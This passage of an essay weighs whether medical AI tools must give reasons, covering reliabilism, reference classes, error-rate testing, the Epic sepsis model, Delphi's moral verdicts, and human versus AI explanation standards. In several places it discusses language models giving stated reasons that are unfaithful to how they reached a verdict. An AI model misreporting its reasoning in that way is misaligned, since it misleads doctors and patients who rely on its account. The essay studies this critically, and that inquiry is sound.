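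Evidence that people can look up also seems to help. In the large language-model experiment, source citations and inconsistencies within incorrect explanations were both associated with less overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the AI's explanations in their decisions tended to trust the system more, while people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. The link with explanations was weak, accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation, and distrust could be the cause rather than the effect of looking at the evidence. Still, the hospital could easily require each paragraph to link to the test results it mentions.

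Reasons can also help when the mistake is obvious to anyone who knows the setting. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. A doctor can easily see that the visit happened because staff already expected the patient to die, and that the prediction may fail if visiting habits change. But this example comes from researchers who examined the model, not from a doctor reading about one patient at a time.

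A plain statement of accuracy is sometimes more useful than an explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two ways people lose the benefit of good advice. They may follow it too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it about the right amount but in the wrong cases. Only the second is a failure to tell good advice from bad. In the paper's reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people who saw heatmaps and people who saw the model's accuracy had similar losses of the first kind, but those who saw the accuracy had smaller losses of the second. So the score tool's seller might help doctors more by showing a tested accuracy figure on the screen than by adding a post hoc explainer.

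The hospital could also ask the language model to argue against its own answer. *Dissenting Explanations* proposes showing people an explanation for the opposite answer to reduce overreliance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends combining independent human and AI judgments, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did, instead of giving people advice. Keeping the judgments independent would prevent a persuasive explanation from swaying the doctor, but she also couldn't use a good one to correct herself.

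### Measuring the gap in a hospital

Most of these experiments differ from the hospital's situation. Danry's and Krügel's participants were members of the public answering questions online, and the clinicians saw heatmaps rather than written explanations. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied how people without medical training read radiology reports. It used explanations that picked out important words, and warns that its results may not apply to systems such as ChatGPT. None of the experiments followed doctors for months as they read a language model's reasons about their own patients, or tested whether patients can use such reasons to decide when to challenge a verdict.

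Newer studies are more realistic. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians interviewed patients played by a language model, and the researchers looked for diagnoses that matched the AI's incorrect suggestions. But the patients were simulated and the cases were deliberately difficult, so the study could not measure effects on health.

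Mistakes are also much more common in experiments than they should be in a hospital. About half of the verdicts in Danry's experiment were wrong, and half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's came from the biased model. Participants may have become suspicious after seeing so many errors. A doctor whose system is wrong once in ten cases, or once in a hundred, has less reason to stay alert, so b may be higher in ordinary work than in these studies.

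The hospital can measure its own doctors' pass rates, but 100 past patients are too few because the language model was wrong about only ten of them. If doctors accept two of those ten wrong verdicts, the 95 per cent interval for b runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. If they accept 20 out of 100, it runs from about 13 to 29 per cent. At the model's error rate, the hospital would need about 1,000 past patients to find 100 wrong verdicts. To save time, it could show doctors all the wrong verdicts and only some of the right ones, but mistakes would then again be more common than in practice.

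The hospital could also test whether doctors use the content of the reasons at all. For past patients, it could show some doctors the model's verdict with a paragraph of reasons that don't match the record. If these doctors accept the verdict as often as doctors who see the original paragraph, they are probably not checking the reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small trial of this kind with ten cases. The researchers shuffled the factors in the explanations and their assigned contributions, then showed clinicians the faulty versions without telling them about the changes.

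## How far reliability can be established without reasons

The score tool's rate of 92 correct verdicts out of 100 is an average over the patients in the hospital's test. A doctor treating one patient wants to know how often the tool is right about similar patients, and someone has to decide which patients count as similar. If test results alone cannot settle that, a tool that gives no reasons may have a good record and still leave her unsure whether to believe its score for that patient.

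### One verdict, many success rates

Only a type of process has a success rate, and the process behind any one belief belongs to many types. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman noticed it when he first proposed reliabilism, and Conee and Feldman (1998) turned it into an objection to the whole theory in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and believes there is a maple near the house. She is using her eyesight, which is fairly reliable. She is also recognising a tree by the shape of its leaves, which is more reliable, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually very unreliable, although Smith can see through this one because it is a window. Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory does not determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

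Statisticians call a similar difficulty the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who observed in 1949 that one person or event belongs to many classes, which give different probabilities.

Suppose 95 per cent of the hospital's patients have common kidney problems, and the score tool is correct for 94 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent have rare diseases, and the tool is correct for 54 per cent of these patients. Its overall accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.54, or 92 per cent.

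| Patients | Number scored | Correct verdicts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common problems | 9,500 | 94% | 570 |
| Rare diseases | 500 | 54% | 230 |
| All | 10,000 | 92% | 800 |

A tool that is wrong about patients with rare diseases nearly half the time is little help to such a patient, and the 92 per cent figure would mislead her doctor. The hospital's test of 100 patients would probably not have revealed the problem, because only about five of them would have rare diseases. If the tool was right about three of those five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy on such patients would run from 15 to 95 per cent.

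Splitting the results into groups does not always produce a single accuracy figure for a patient. Suppose the patient is also under 40, and the tool is right for 97 per cent of patients under 40. If the hospital has never tested the tool on anyone under 40 with her disease, it has two correct figures, 54 per cent for her disease and 97 per cent for her age group.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* denies that this is a real problem, because it holds that people construct probabilities rather than discover them. On that view, this patient has no true probability for the hospital to find, but her doctor still has to choose one to act on. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) states the reliabilist position carefully, equating the chance of a true belief with the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations." The difficulty is deciding which situations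 are relevant.

### How reliabilists choose the class

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a principle, so nobody can pick a different type for each case to get the answer they want. It must classify beliefs plausibly. It must remain a form of reliabilism, which rules out dividing all processes into "based on good evidence" and "based on bad evidence". They conclude that the prospects of meeting these conditions are "worse than bleak." The first condition is useful in the hospital, since a seller who chooses the group after seeing the results can usually find one in which the tool did well. The hospital can prevent this by listing the groups before the test.

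The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Erik Olsson relies on the way people ordinarily describe things. People shown a Labrador nearly always say "dog" rather than "animal" or "Labrador", and in one study at least 530 of 540 answers used the same middle-level word. Martin Jönsson found similar agreement when he showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how they had done so. This agreement may explain how people judge Smith, but it doesn't help the patient with a rare disease. Most people would say that her doctor "went by the computer". That description puts her in the class of everyone the tool scores, so the reliability figure is again 92 per cent.

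James Beebe's reply works better for this patient. He would start with the broadest class of cases that use the same procedure and divide it wherever a division makes a statistical difference to success. Common and rare diseases would therefore go into separate classes. The relevant class is the broadest one that includes the patient and can't be divided further in this way. Julien Dutant and Olsson object that the dividing may never stop until each class contains only correct verdicts or only errors. The tool would then be either 100 per cent or 0 per cent reliable for every patient, and calling it reliable would mean only that its verdict was correct in that case.

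Very narrow types cause another problem, which Conee and Feldman illustrate with a man called Jones. He believes nine is the magic number for elms, so when he counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, he concludes that the tree is an elm. If those notches occur only on elms, a type that includes just this leaf pattern and this conclusion is perfectly reliable, so under the theory his numerology ranks as high as a botanist's knowledge.

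Other reliabilists argue that everyone has the problem. Juan Comesaña points out that their opponents require a belief to be based on good evidence, and that explaining "based on" raises the same question about types. Goldman gives the example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots. A friend watching can see that her method is reliable without being able to specify it. That seems right about her usual shots, but her record is a poor guide to how she would shoot from the far end of the court. Similarly, a predictor's overall record is a poor guide to how reliable it is for the patient with a rare disease.

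The hospital can make some progress without solving the philosophical problem. Suppose the score tool gives 300 patients an average risk of 10 per cent, and the language model gives the same patients 40 per cent. They can't both be right about the group, and the hospital can follow the patients to see how many develop kidney failure. Repeating this wherever the two products disagree would remove many of the large errors about groups, though it would not establish the risk of any one patient.

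The hospital can also test how stable a single verdict is. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* argues that a reliable model can still fail to give knowledge, and considers a further condition, safety, which is roughly that the belief could not easily have been false. The hospital could change a patient's recorded creatinine by less than the laboratory's margin of error and run the tool again. A verdict that stays the same may still be wrong, but if it flips, her doctor should not rely on it, however accurate the tool is on average.

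Reasons can help people decide where to look for errors, which test results do not. Muscles produce creatinine, so a patient who has lost a lot of muscle can have a normal level while their kidneys are failing. A specialist who knows that the tool relies heavily on creatinine would test it on frail patients first. Even without reasons for individual scores, she might think of this from a list of the tool's inputs, but she would not know how much weight the tool gives creatinine.

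### What it costs to rule out rare errors

Suppose the hospital wants to be sure that the tool rarely makes one especially dangerous mistake, such as giving a low score to somebody who needs dialysis within days. It sets a limit of one such mistake per 1,000 patients. If the true rate is p, the chance that one patient passes through without the mistake is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent patients all do is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs a test so long that a tool with exactly that rate would get through it without a mistake no more than 5 per cent of the time:

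0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A system must be tested on about 3,000 patients without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. For an error limit p, the number of patients required is n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n ≈ 3/p. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients.

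A tool that meets the limit can also fail the test. If it makes the mistake in 1 patient in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 patients without one. If it makes a single mistake, the hospital needs about 4,700 patients in all to show that the rate is below the limit.

These figures assume that the cases are independent. If the hospital uses ten readings from each of 300 patients, and the tool tends to get all ten of a patient's readings right or all ten wrong, the hospital learns about as much as it would from 300 independent cases, which is enough to rule out a rate above 1 in 100. The figures also apply only to the class of cases that the hospital tested. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 among patients with rare diseases, the hospital would need 3,000 such patients. It would have to test about 60,000 patients altogether to find them,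 which would take six years at 10,000 patients a year.

Paul Humphreys, who raised the problem of epistemic opacity, argues that an egregious error should make people withdraw their judgment that an algorithm is reliable, even if the error is statistically insignificant. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* defends computational reliabilism against this challenge. Humphreys is right that an average can hide a disastrous error, but one such error is poor evidence of how often they happen. One in 3,000 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. It would make more sense for the hospital to set separate limits for serious and minor errors, and to find out how the serious one happened. Durán's other reliability indicators, such as how the developers collected their data, could help with that.

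### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Even a very large test only covers the conditions in which the hospital ran it. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by the way it polarises light. This works well until they meet a pool of oil, which polarises light even more strongly, and they land in it and get stuck. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models often achieve impressive accuracy in training and then fail spectacularly in real use.

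Epic, the company that sold hospitals the deterioration algorithm during the pandemic, also sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of American hospitals used it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an area under the curve of between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

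Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert level that Wong and colleagues examined, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases. It missed 67 per cent of the cases, and about seven in eight alarms were false. Overall accuracy would have been a bad guide to the model's value, because a model that never raised an alarm would have been correct for about 93 per cent of the stays.

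Differences between hospitals may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis and its onset differently. The original figures may therefore have been too high even for the hospitals where Epic obtained them. Either way, a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have overestimated how well the model worked on its own patients.

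Reliability also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the temporality problem and gives the example of weather forecasts, which are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago. A medical tool can also become less reliable. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration requested public comment on measuring how AI medical devices perform in the real world. The agency warned that changes in patients, clinical practice and data can degrade performance. It also asked how hospitals and manufacturers detect this and what should trigger a new assessment, which suggests that there was no settled method.

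Suppose the hospital scores 200 patients a month. If overall accuracy falls from 92 to 84 per cent, monthly errors double from 16 to 32, and staff should notice within a month or two. But if accuracy falls from 54 to 30 per cent among the ten patients with rare diseases, that adds only two or three errors a month, which staff could easily miss for a year amid normal variation.

The hospital's response to the scores also distorts the results. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients with high scores would have developed kidney failure, and early treatment prevents it in 30 of them. The tool then appears to have been right about only 30 patients, when it was right about 60. The tool can also look more accurate than it is, if the hospital counts a score as correct whenever it matches the diagnosis of a doctor who had already seen the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story in which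 a driver called Roxanne makes the same mistake. She has no independent reason to trust her fuel gauge, but each time it reads "full" she concludes that the tank is full, and so that the gauge was right again. After many such readings she decides that the gauge is reliable, although she could never have caught an error this way.

### Whether reasons would have exposed the fault sooner

A pneumonia study from the 1990s is the best evidence that readable rules can reveal errors that accuracy tests miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers trained several models on the same records to predict patients' risk of death. The neural network was the most accurate. Another method produced a set of rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Doctors recognised at once that this reflected the intensive care that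 patients with asthma received. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

More testing on old records could not have revealed the danger, because the prediction was correct for patients who had received the usual care. A reason made the danger visible before the system was used, while accuracy figures could have shown it only after hospitals had sent asthma patients home and some had died.

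But the warning came from a different, interpretable model, not from any reasons the neural network gave. A language model trained on the same records might not have supplied it, because its stated reasons would have exposed the fault only if they were faithful to how it made the prediction. If it had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk, it could still have cited the patient's age and normal blood pressure, since medical textbooks give those as reasons for optimism, but not asthma.

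The sepsis model is a more mixed case. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues reported another study of it at Michigan. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 per cent of the time. The figure was 53 per cent when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for suspected serious infection. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. If an alert had come with the reason "antibiotics ordered", a nurse could have seen that it contained no new information.

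Reasons would have helped less with the 1,709 cases that the model missed, because it raised no alarm and there would have been no explanation to read. Wong and colleagues found those cases by comparing alerts with outcomes. Blackman and Veerapen argue that poor generalisation is a fault in an algorithm and its training data, and that people can identify it from open records of how developers built the algorithm, without an explanation of each output. Their argument fits the sepsis model fairly well, since a list of its inputs and a clear definition of sepsis would have prompted most of the right questions. It fits the pneumonia model less well, because asthma belongs on any sensible list of inputs, and only someone who saw whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk would have known there was a problem.

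### Moral verdicts without an answer key

All these tests depend on eventually learning the right answer. Kidney failure shows up in blood tests, but no later event will show whether the hospital should have given its last specialist appointment to a 30-year-old father or to a 70-year-old who had waited longer. A hospital that asks an AI system that question has nothing obvious to compare the answer with.

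In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system built to predict moral verdicts. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it on about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, many of them from paid online workers. A user typed in an action, and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". The verdict could change with context, so that killing a bear was wrong but killing one to save a child was okay. People who checked its verdicts agreed with about 92 per cent of them.

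That figure is the same as the score tool's, but it measures how often Delphi matched people's opinions, whereas the score tool was right about what happened to 92 patients. A system that matched white opinion in the American South in 1850 equally well would have approved of slavery. Delphi also made the kind of mistake that worries Humphreys. When users asked whether they should commit genocide if it made everybody happy, it answered that they should. Few people would take moral advice from a person who said that, even if her other views were sensible.

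Some moral questions, such as the genocide question, do have answers that nearly everyone accepts. The hospital could use such questions to reject a bad system. But success on easy questions is weak evidence of success on hard ones, just as accuracy on common kidney problems is weak evidence of accuracy on rare diseases.

### Deferring to a reliable moral adviser

Suppose the hospital somehow established that a system's moral verdicts were usually right. Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people would still have a strong reason not to defer to it. She describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a friend she knows is trustworthy. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

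Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which means grasping why it is wrong. Someone with that understanding can explain it in her own words and work out the answer in similar cases, such as wearing leather. Hills thinks this matters because people should be able to justify themselves to others and should do the right thing because of what makes it right, which Eleanor can't yet do.

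In *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), Paulina Sliwa replies that relying on others in moral matters is not especially wrong. People often ask for moral advice when a decision is difficult or when they suspect that self-interest is distorting their judgment, and this usually seems wise. Cases like Eleanor's seem odd for other reasons. Eating meat is controversial, so it is hard to tell whose opinion to trust, and if someone had to ask whether cruelty is wrong, we would worry that she didn't already know. Sliwa also argues that a person who seeks advice because she wants to do right, and then acts on it, can deserve credit for what she does.

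Sliwa seems right about a person who would otherwise do harm. A doctor who is about to favour a friend's mother for the appointment should defer to good advice rather than act on her own understanding. Hills's argument is stronger for the hospital, which has to justify its decision to the 70-year-old who loses the appointment and cannot do so by telling him that the system is usually right about ethics.

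For Hills, a verdict without reasons, like Delphi's, is the least useful kind of advice, while an argument might help the doctor understand the question. She can learn from a good argument even if it played no part in the system's verdict. But she has to think about it, and the participants who read ChatGPT's advice about the runaway trolley followed it about as readily without an argument as with one. For Sliwa, it matters more whether the adviser is good, so the doctor needs evidence of that before she defers. She can judge a human adviser partly by how he reasons about cases she already understands, which supports wanting reasons from a machine too.

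### Testing moral reasoning

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 on the moral competence of language models. All but one examined the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with some reference standard, such as the opinions of experts or online workers. Only 33 asked the models to justify their answers. Snoswell and colleagues object that there is often no single correct answer to use as a standard, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. They want researchers to look more at the quality of the reasoning, at whether verdicts are consistent, and at whether verdicts fall within the range that reasonable people could accept. Only ten of the papers had tested whether verdicts fell within that range.

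They also found that nearly all the tests give the model a description in which the morally important facts already stand out. By their count, only one required a model to find those facts in raw information, and only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. Patient records don't single out the morally important facts, so a model that answers well when told that a patient refused treatment under pressure from her son may do badly if the only sign of this is a nurse's note on page 40.

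In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities made a related proposal in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where the philosopher and co-author Joshua May works, quotes their claim that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale." On this view, a model that gives the right answer by imitating familiar text may fail on an unfamiliar case, whereas one that responds to the right considerations will probably still get it right. We want to know how the pneumonia model used asthma for much the same reason.

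One suggestion is to test a model on cases it is unlikely to have seen, and whose surface features suggest the wrong answer. For example, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son and the son's wife can have a child. A competent model might raise concerns about the man being both the child's father and grandfather, but it should not treat the case as incest merely because the wording resembles descriptions of incest.

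Tests like this do not require agreement on the verdict. People who disagree about whether a younger patient should come first may still agree that her chance of recovery is relevant and her surname is not. The hospital could change the surname and check that the verdict stays the same, then change the chance of recovery and see whether the verdict changes. This would work even with a system like Delphi, which gives no reasons, so competence can be partly tested without them. But many sets of considerations would produce the same answers to a few dozen altered cases, and faithful reasons would help narrow down which set the system uses.

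A model that reasons well about morality in a test may still behave badly. Snoswell and colleagues note that language models understand moral concepts much better than they act on them, and that a model's understanding does not predict whether it will act accordingly. A model could explain why a patient's surname is irrelevant to her place in the queue and still rank patients differently when their surnames change. The hospital would discover this only by checking the rankings.

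## Whether human decision-makers are a fair comparison

Doctors also give reasons that differ from their actual ones, and hospitals still let them treat patients. If a doctor can refer a patient on a hunch and write "rising creatinine" on the form, it seems unfair to ban the score tool for giving no reasons, or to test whether the language model's reasons are faithful when nobody tests the doctor's.

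Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, say it is a double standard to demand more explanation from AI systems than from people. They think people should have some right to an explanation, but object to demands for an account of a system's inner workings, which nobody asks of a person. For example, a House of Lords committee opposed deploying any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people can't meet this standard either. An applicant's clothes may sway a loan officer within seconds. A judge may decide what is fair first and look for a precedent afterwards, and appeal courts rarely overturn her view of whether a witness was honest.

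Zerilli and colleagues take their own standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining behaviour. To explain why Mary stays at home on Saturday night, one could describe the chemistry of her brain (the physical stance), how its parts work together (the design stance), or her wish to save money for a house (the intentional stance). People nearly always want the intentional kind of explanation. For an algorithm, Zerilli and colleagues suggest listing how much each factor counted, or saying what would have changed the result. An insurer might tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. They therefore welcome tools such as LIME, which explain a system by approximating it from outside.

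They think the strictness of oversight should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. To the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people, they answer that a supreme court can too. This answer overlooks that a tool repeats the same mistake wherever hospitals use it, while a patient whom one doctor refuses may do better with another who has a different bias.

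Zerilli and colleagues also allow that a stricter standard for AI would probably be right if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. This exception could cover many cases, since hospitals mostly buy such tools hoping they will outperform doctors.

### People who misreport why they did something

Much of the evidence that people misreport their reasons goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). The paper argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that when asked for reasons, they name whatever cause seems plausible. In its best-known example, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. The hint test for language models has the same design.

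Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In one, people who were afraid of snakes heard what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up when they saw a slide announcing an electric shock, but not when they saw snakes. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless, yet did not say they were less afraid. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions shifted towards what they had written. When researchers asked these people what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

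A doctor who changes her mind after seeing a score may sincerely say she meant to refer the patient all along, unless the hospital has a record of her earlier decision.

These results do not show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, as rising creatinine would be. Critics who reanalysed another of Nisbett's experiments found clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes. The stocking study is also still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical interpretations of it misidentify what introspection is supposed to detect.

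### Defending a choice they had not made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. The experimenters showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

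Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Counting swaps they reported later, they detected no more than 26 per cent. Some gave reasons that could not have applied to their original choice, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had chosen, for instance praising a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between the reasons for real choices and the reasons for swapped ones.

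Researchers call this choice blindness. It does not seem to be mere carelessness, since *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people miss such manipulations even when researchers take attention and engagement into account. But the experiment shows only that people can sincerely invent a reason after being tricked, not how often they do so when nobody has tricked them. A doctor explaining a referral has the blood tests in front of her, and nobody has misled her about which patient she referred. The 13 per cent also cannot be compared with a language model's score on the hint test, because it measures how often people noticed a swap, not how often their reasons were faithful. These studies therefore show that human explanations can be unreliable, but not that they are as unreliable as a model's.

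### Asking more of systems that people design

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. They agree with Zerilli and colleagues that decisions should be as transparent as possible without unreasonable burdens. They argue that algorithms can often be more transparent than people, because engineers have better access to an algorithm's design than anyone has to the brain's.

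Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned. On the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was going up and "decided" to push its nose down. That description doesn't help people trying to prevent another crash, because they need to know that the system depended on a single sensor.

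Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design can explain what people do, too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities at strangers, the disorder explains the shouting better than any wish to insult them. But researchers usually can't trace a person's decision to the wiring of her brain, and they can't easily change the wiring. Designers can change an algorithm, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think people bear more responsibility for what it does and should normally hold it to a higher standard. They allow exceptions, for example where the higher standard would prevent a breakthrough.

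This argument is convincing for investigating failures. If the score tool treats a missing blood test as a normal one, the hospital needs to find the fault in the program. It is less convincing for a single referral, because engineers can know how they built a neural network without knowing why it gave one patient a high score.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument concerns systems whose reasons may have no translation into ordinary language. They imagine a network that recognises dogs from 1,200 pixel values. One of the features that decides its answer might be

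x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the value of a pixel. No ordinary belief, such as that dogs have four legs, corresponds to this feature. An explainer could offer an approximation in words, but nobody could check whether it captured the feature faithfully. They conclude that the intentional stance does not apply to such a network, which leaves only explanations of its design.

That conclusion would not help a patient much, since she can't use the formula. It gives the hospital more reason to test the system more rigorously, or to give it a less important job, than to explain it in more detail. Writing in plain English doesn't solve the problem for the language model, because the computation behind its verdict may depend on features that are just as hard to describe.

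Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention in a footnote that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy. They don't develop the point, but it matters in practice. The hospital can run the language model overnight on thousands of altered records to find out whether the ward affects its verdicts. Testing a doctor this way would take months, and she would probably notice. Even if her reasons are no more faithful than the model's, it may be reasonable to check the model's more often because checking them is much easier.

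Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, thinks human and AI opacity differ mainly in what they may hide. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people know roughly what to expect. AI systems vary more and change faster, and may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. The neural network that probably learned to treat asthma as protective against pneumonia supports Hill's view, since a doctor would be unlikely to make that mistake. But familiar prejudices can still do great harm, so Hill's argument supports close oversight of AI systems more than it supports relaxed oversight of doctors.

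### Reasons that people try to live up to

The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that the charge of a double standard overlooks how people change their behavior to fit the reasons they give. Suppose a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. People learn from childhood to avoid such criticism, so she will tend to make experience count from then on. Inexperience may not have been why she rejected the first applicant, but her explanation becomes a better guide to how she treats later ones. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping.

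Peters contrasts a human decision-maker with a program that predicts reoffending from ethnicity. A separate explainer might wrongly attribute the program's predictions to age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the data. The explainer does not influence the program, so its explanation remains false until a programmer intervenes. A person who said she had used age would tend to start using it. Peters worries that people may trust AI explanations because they assume that the system, like a person, will try to act consistently with them.

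He finds some support in later studies of choice blindness. When researchers showed people the same faces again, those they had tricked tended to pick the face they had defended over the one they had originally chosen. In another study, researchers misled people about which side of a political question they had taken. This shifted many people's attitudes, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

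These results show that people stick to choices they have defended, but not that they stick to the reasons they gave. To show that they stick to their reasons, researchers would have to test whether someone who praised a woman's dark hair later preferred dark hair in new pairs. Peters's evidence that people do so is partly that they seldom accuse each other of inconsistency. This is weak evidence, because inconsistency is hard to see in single decisions, like those of Babic and Cohen's biased judge. Peters's argument is most plausible where colleagues see many of a person's decisions, and he thinks the effect is probably strongest in fields such as medicine and law, where others check the decisions.

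Mindshaping also doesn't help the first patient, since committing to a reason afterwards cannot change why the doctor turned her away. And it can make a bad reason more influential. A doctor who invents the excuse that a patient is too old to benefit may start to refuse other old patients for that reason.

Peters adds that a doctor's hunches may come from rules learned in training and practised until they became automatic. The doctor may have forgotten the rules, much as Goldman's believer forgot her evidence. Peters concedes that people absorb prejudices in the same way, but thinks machine learning differs because it mostly finds correlations by itself. This contrast is less clear for a language model, which learns partly from text in which people explain their reasons.

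### Whether a language model's reasons bind it

Peters had in mind an explainer separate from the system it explains when claiming that AI explanations have no effect on the decision. That claim does not hold for every language model, because when a model writes its reasons before its verdict, the reasons can influence the verdict, as they apparently did in METR's tests with hard clues.

But his argument is mainly about later decisions. When the hospital submits the next patient's record, the model normally starts again with the same parameters and without what it wrote about the first patient, so those reasons have no effect on the second verdict. If the hospital assesses both patients in one conversation, the earlier reasons stay in the input and may influence the next verdict.

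Nobody seems to have shown that a language model's stated reasons constrain its behaviour in later cases. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answers to similar questions, but the explanation may simply describe a pattern the model already had, so this does not show that giving the explanation made the model more consistent. At least one of GPT-5.2's two answers about the swerving car did not fit the principle it had stated.

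The hospital could test for such an effect by adapting the choice-blindness experiment. The model would assess 100 new patients with one of its earlier explanations in the input, then assess them again with "rising creatinine" replaced by a different reason. If its verdicts changed to fit the reason supplied, stated reasons could influence later cases. The hospital could then save the model's reasons and include them with every new record. But the hospital would then be choosing the rule, and it would do better to write down criteria its specialists had agreed on than to keep whatever reasons the model happened to give first.

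### Equal standards could be higher ones

In later work, Zerilli proposes a fairer comparison between people and machines, in which AI explanations must predict a system's decisions at least as well as people's explanations predict theirs. Peters knew of no study that had made this comparison. The hospital could make it by showing a doctor's explanation of her decision about one patient to a colleague and asking him to predict what she would decide if the record were slightly different. If the model's explanations reduced prediction errors by 40 per cent and the doctors' by only 20, it would be hard to justify demanding better explanations from the model on this ground.

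Even then, the hospital would have learned only that the model doesn't have to explain itself better than doctors do. It could still decide that doctors should explain themselves better. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found in three experiments that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If they are right, patients' acceptance of doctors' reasons is poor evidence that those reasons are good enough.

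Hospitals also do not rely on doctors' explanations alone. Doctors must pass exams and keep a licence, and they can lose their jobs. Zerilli and colleagues answer that machines don't need such incentives because nothing can tempt them to behave badly. That may be true of the score tool, but its seller can still gain by hiding its faults.

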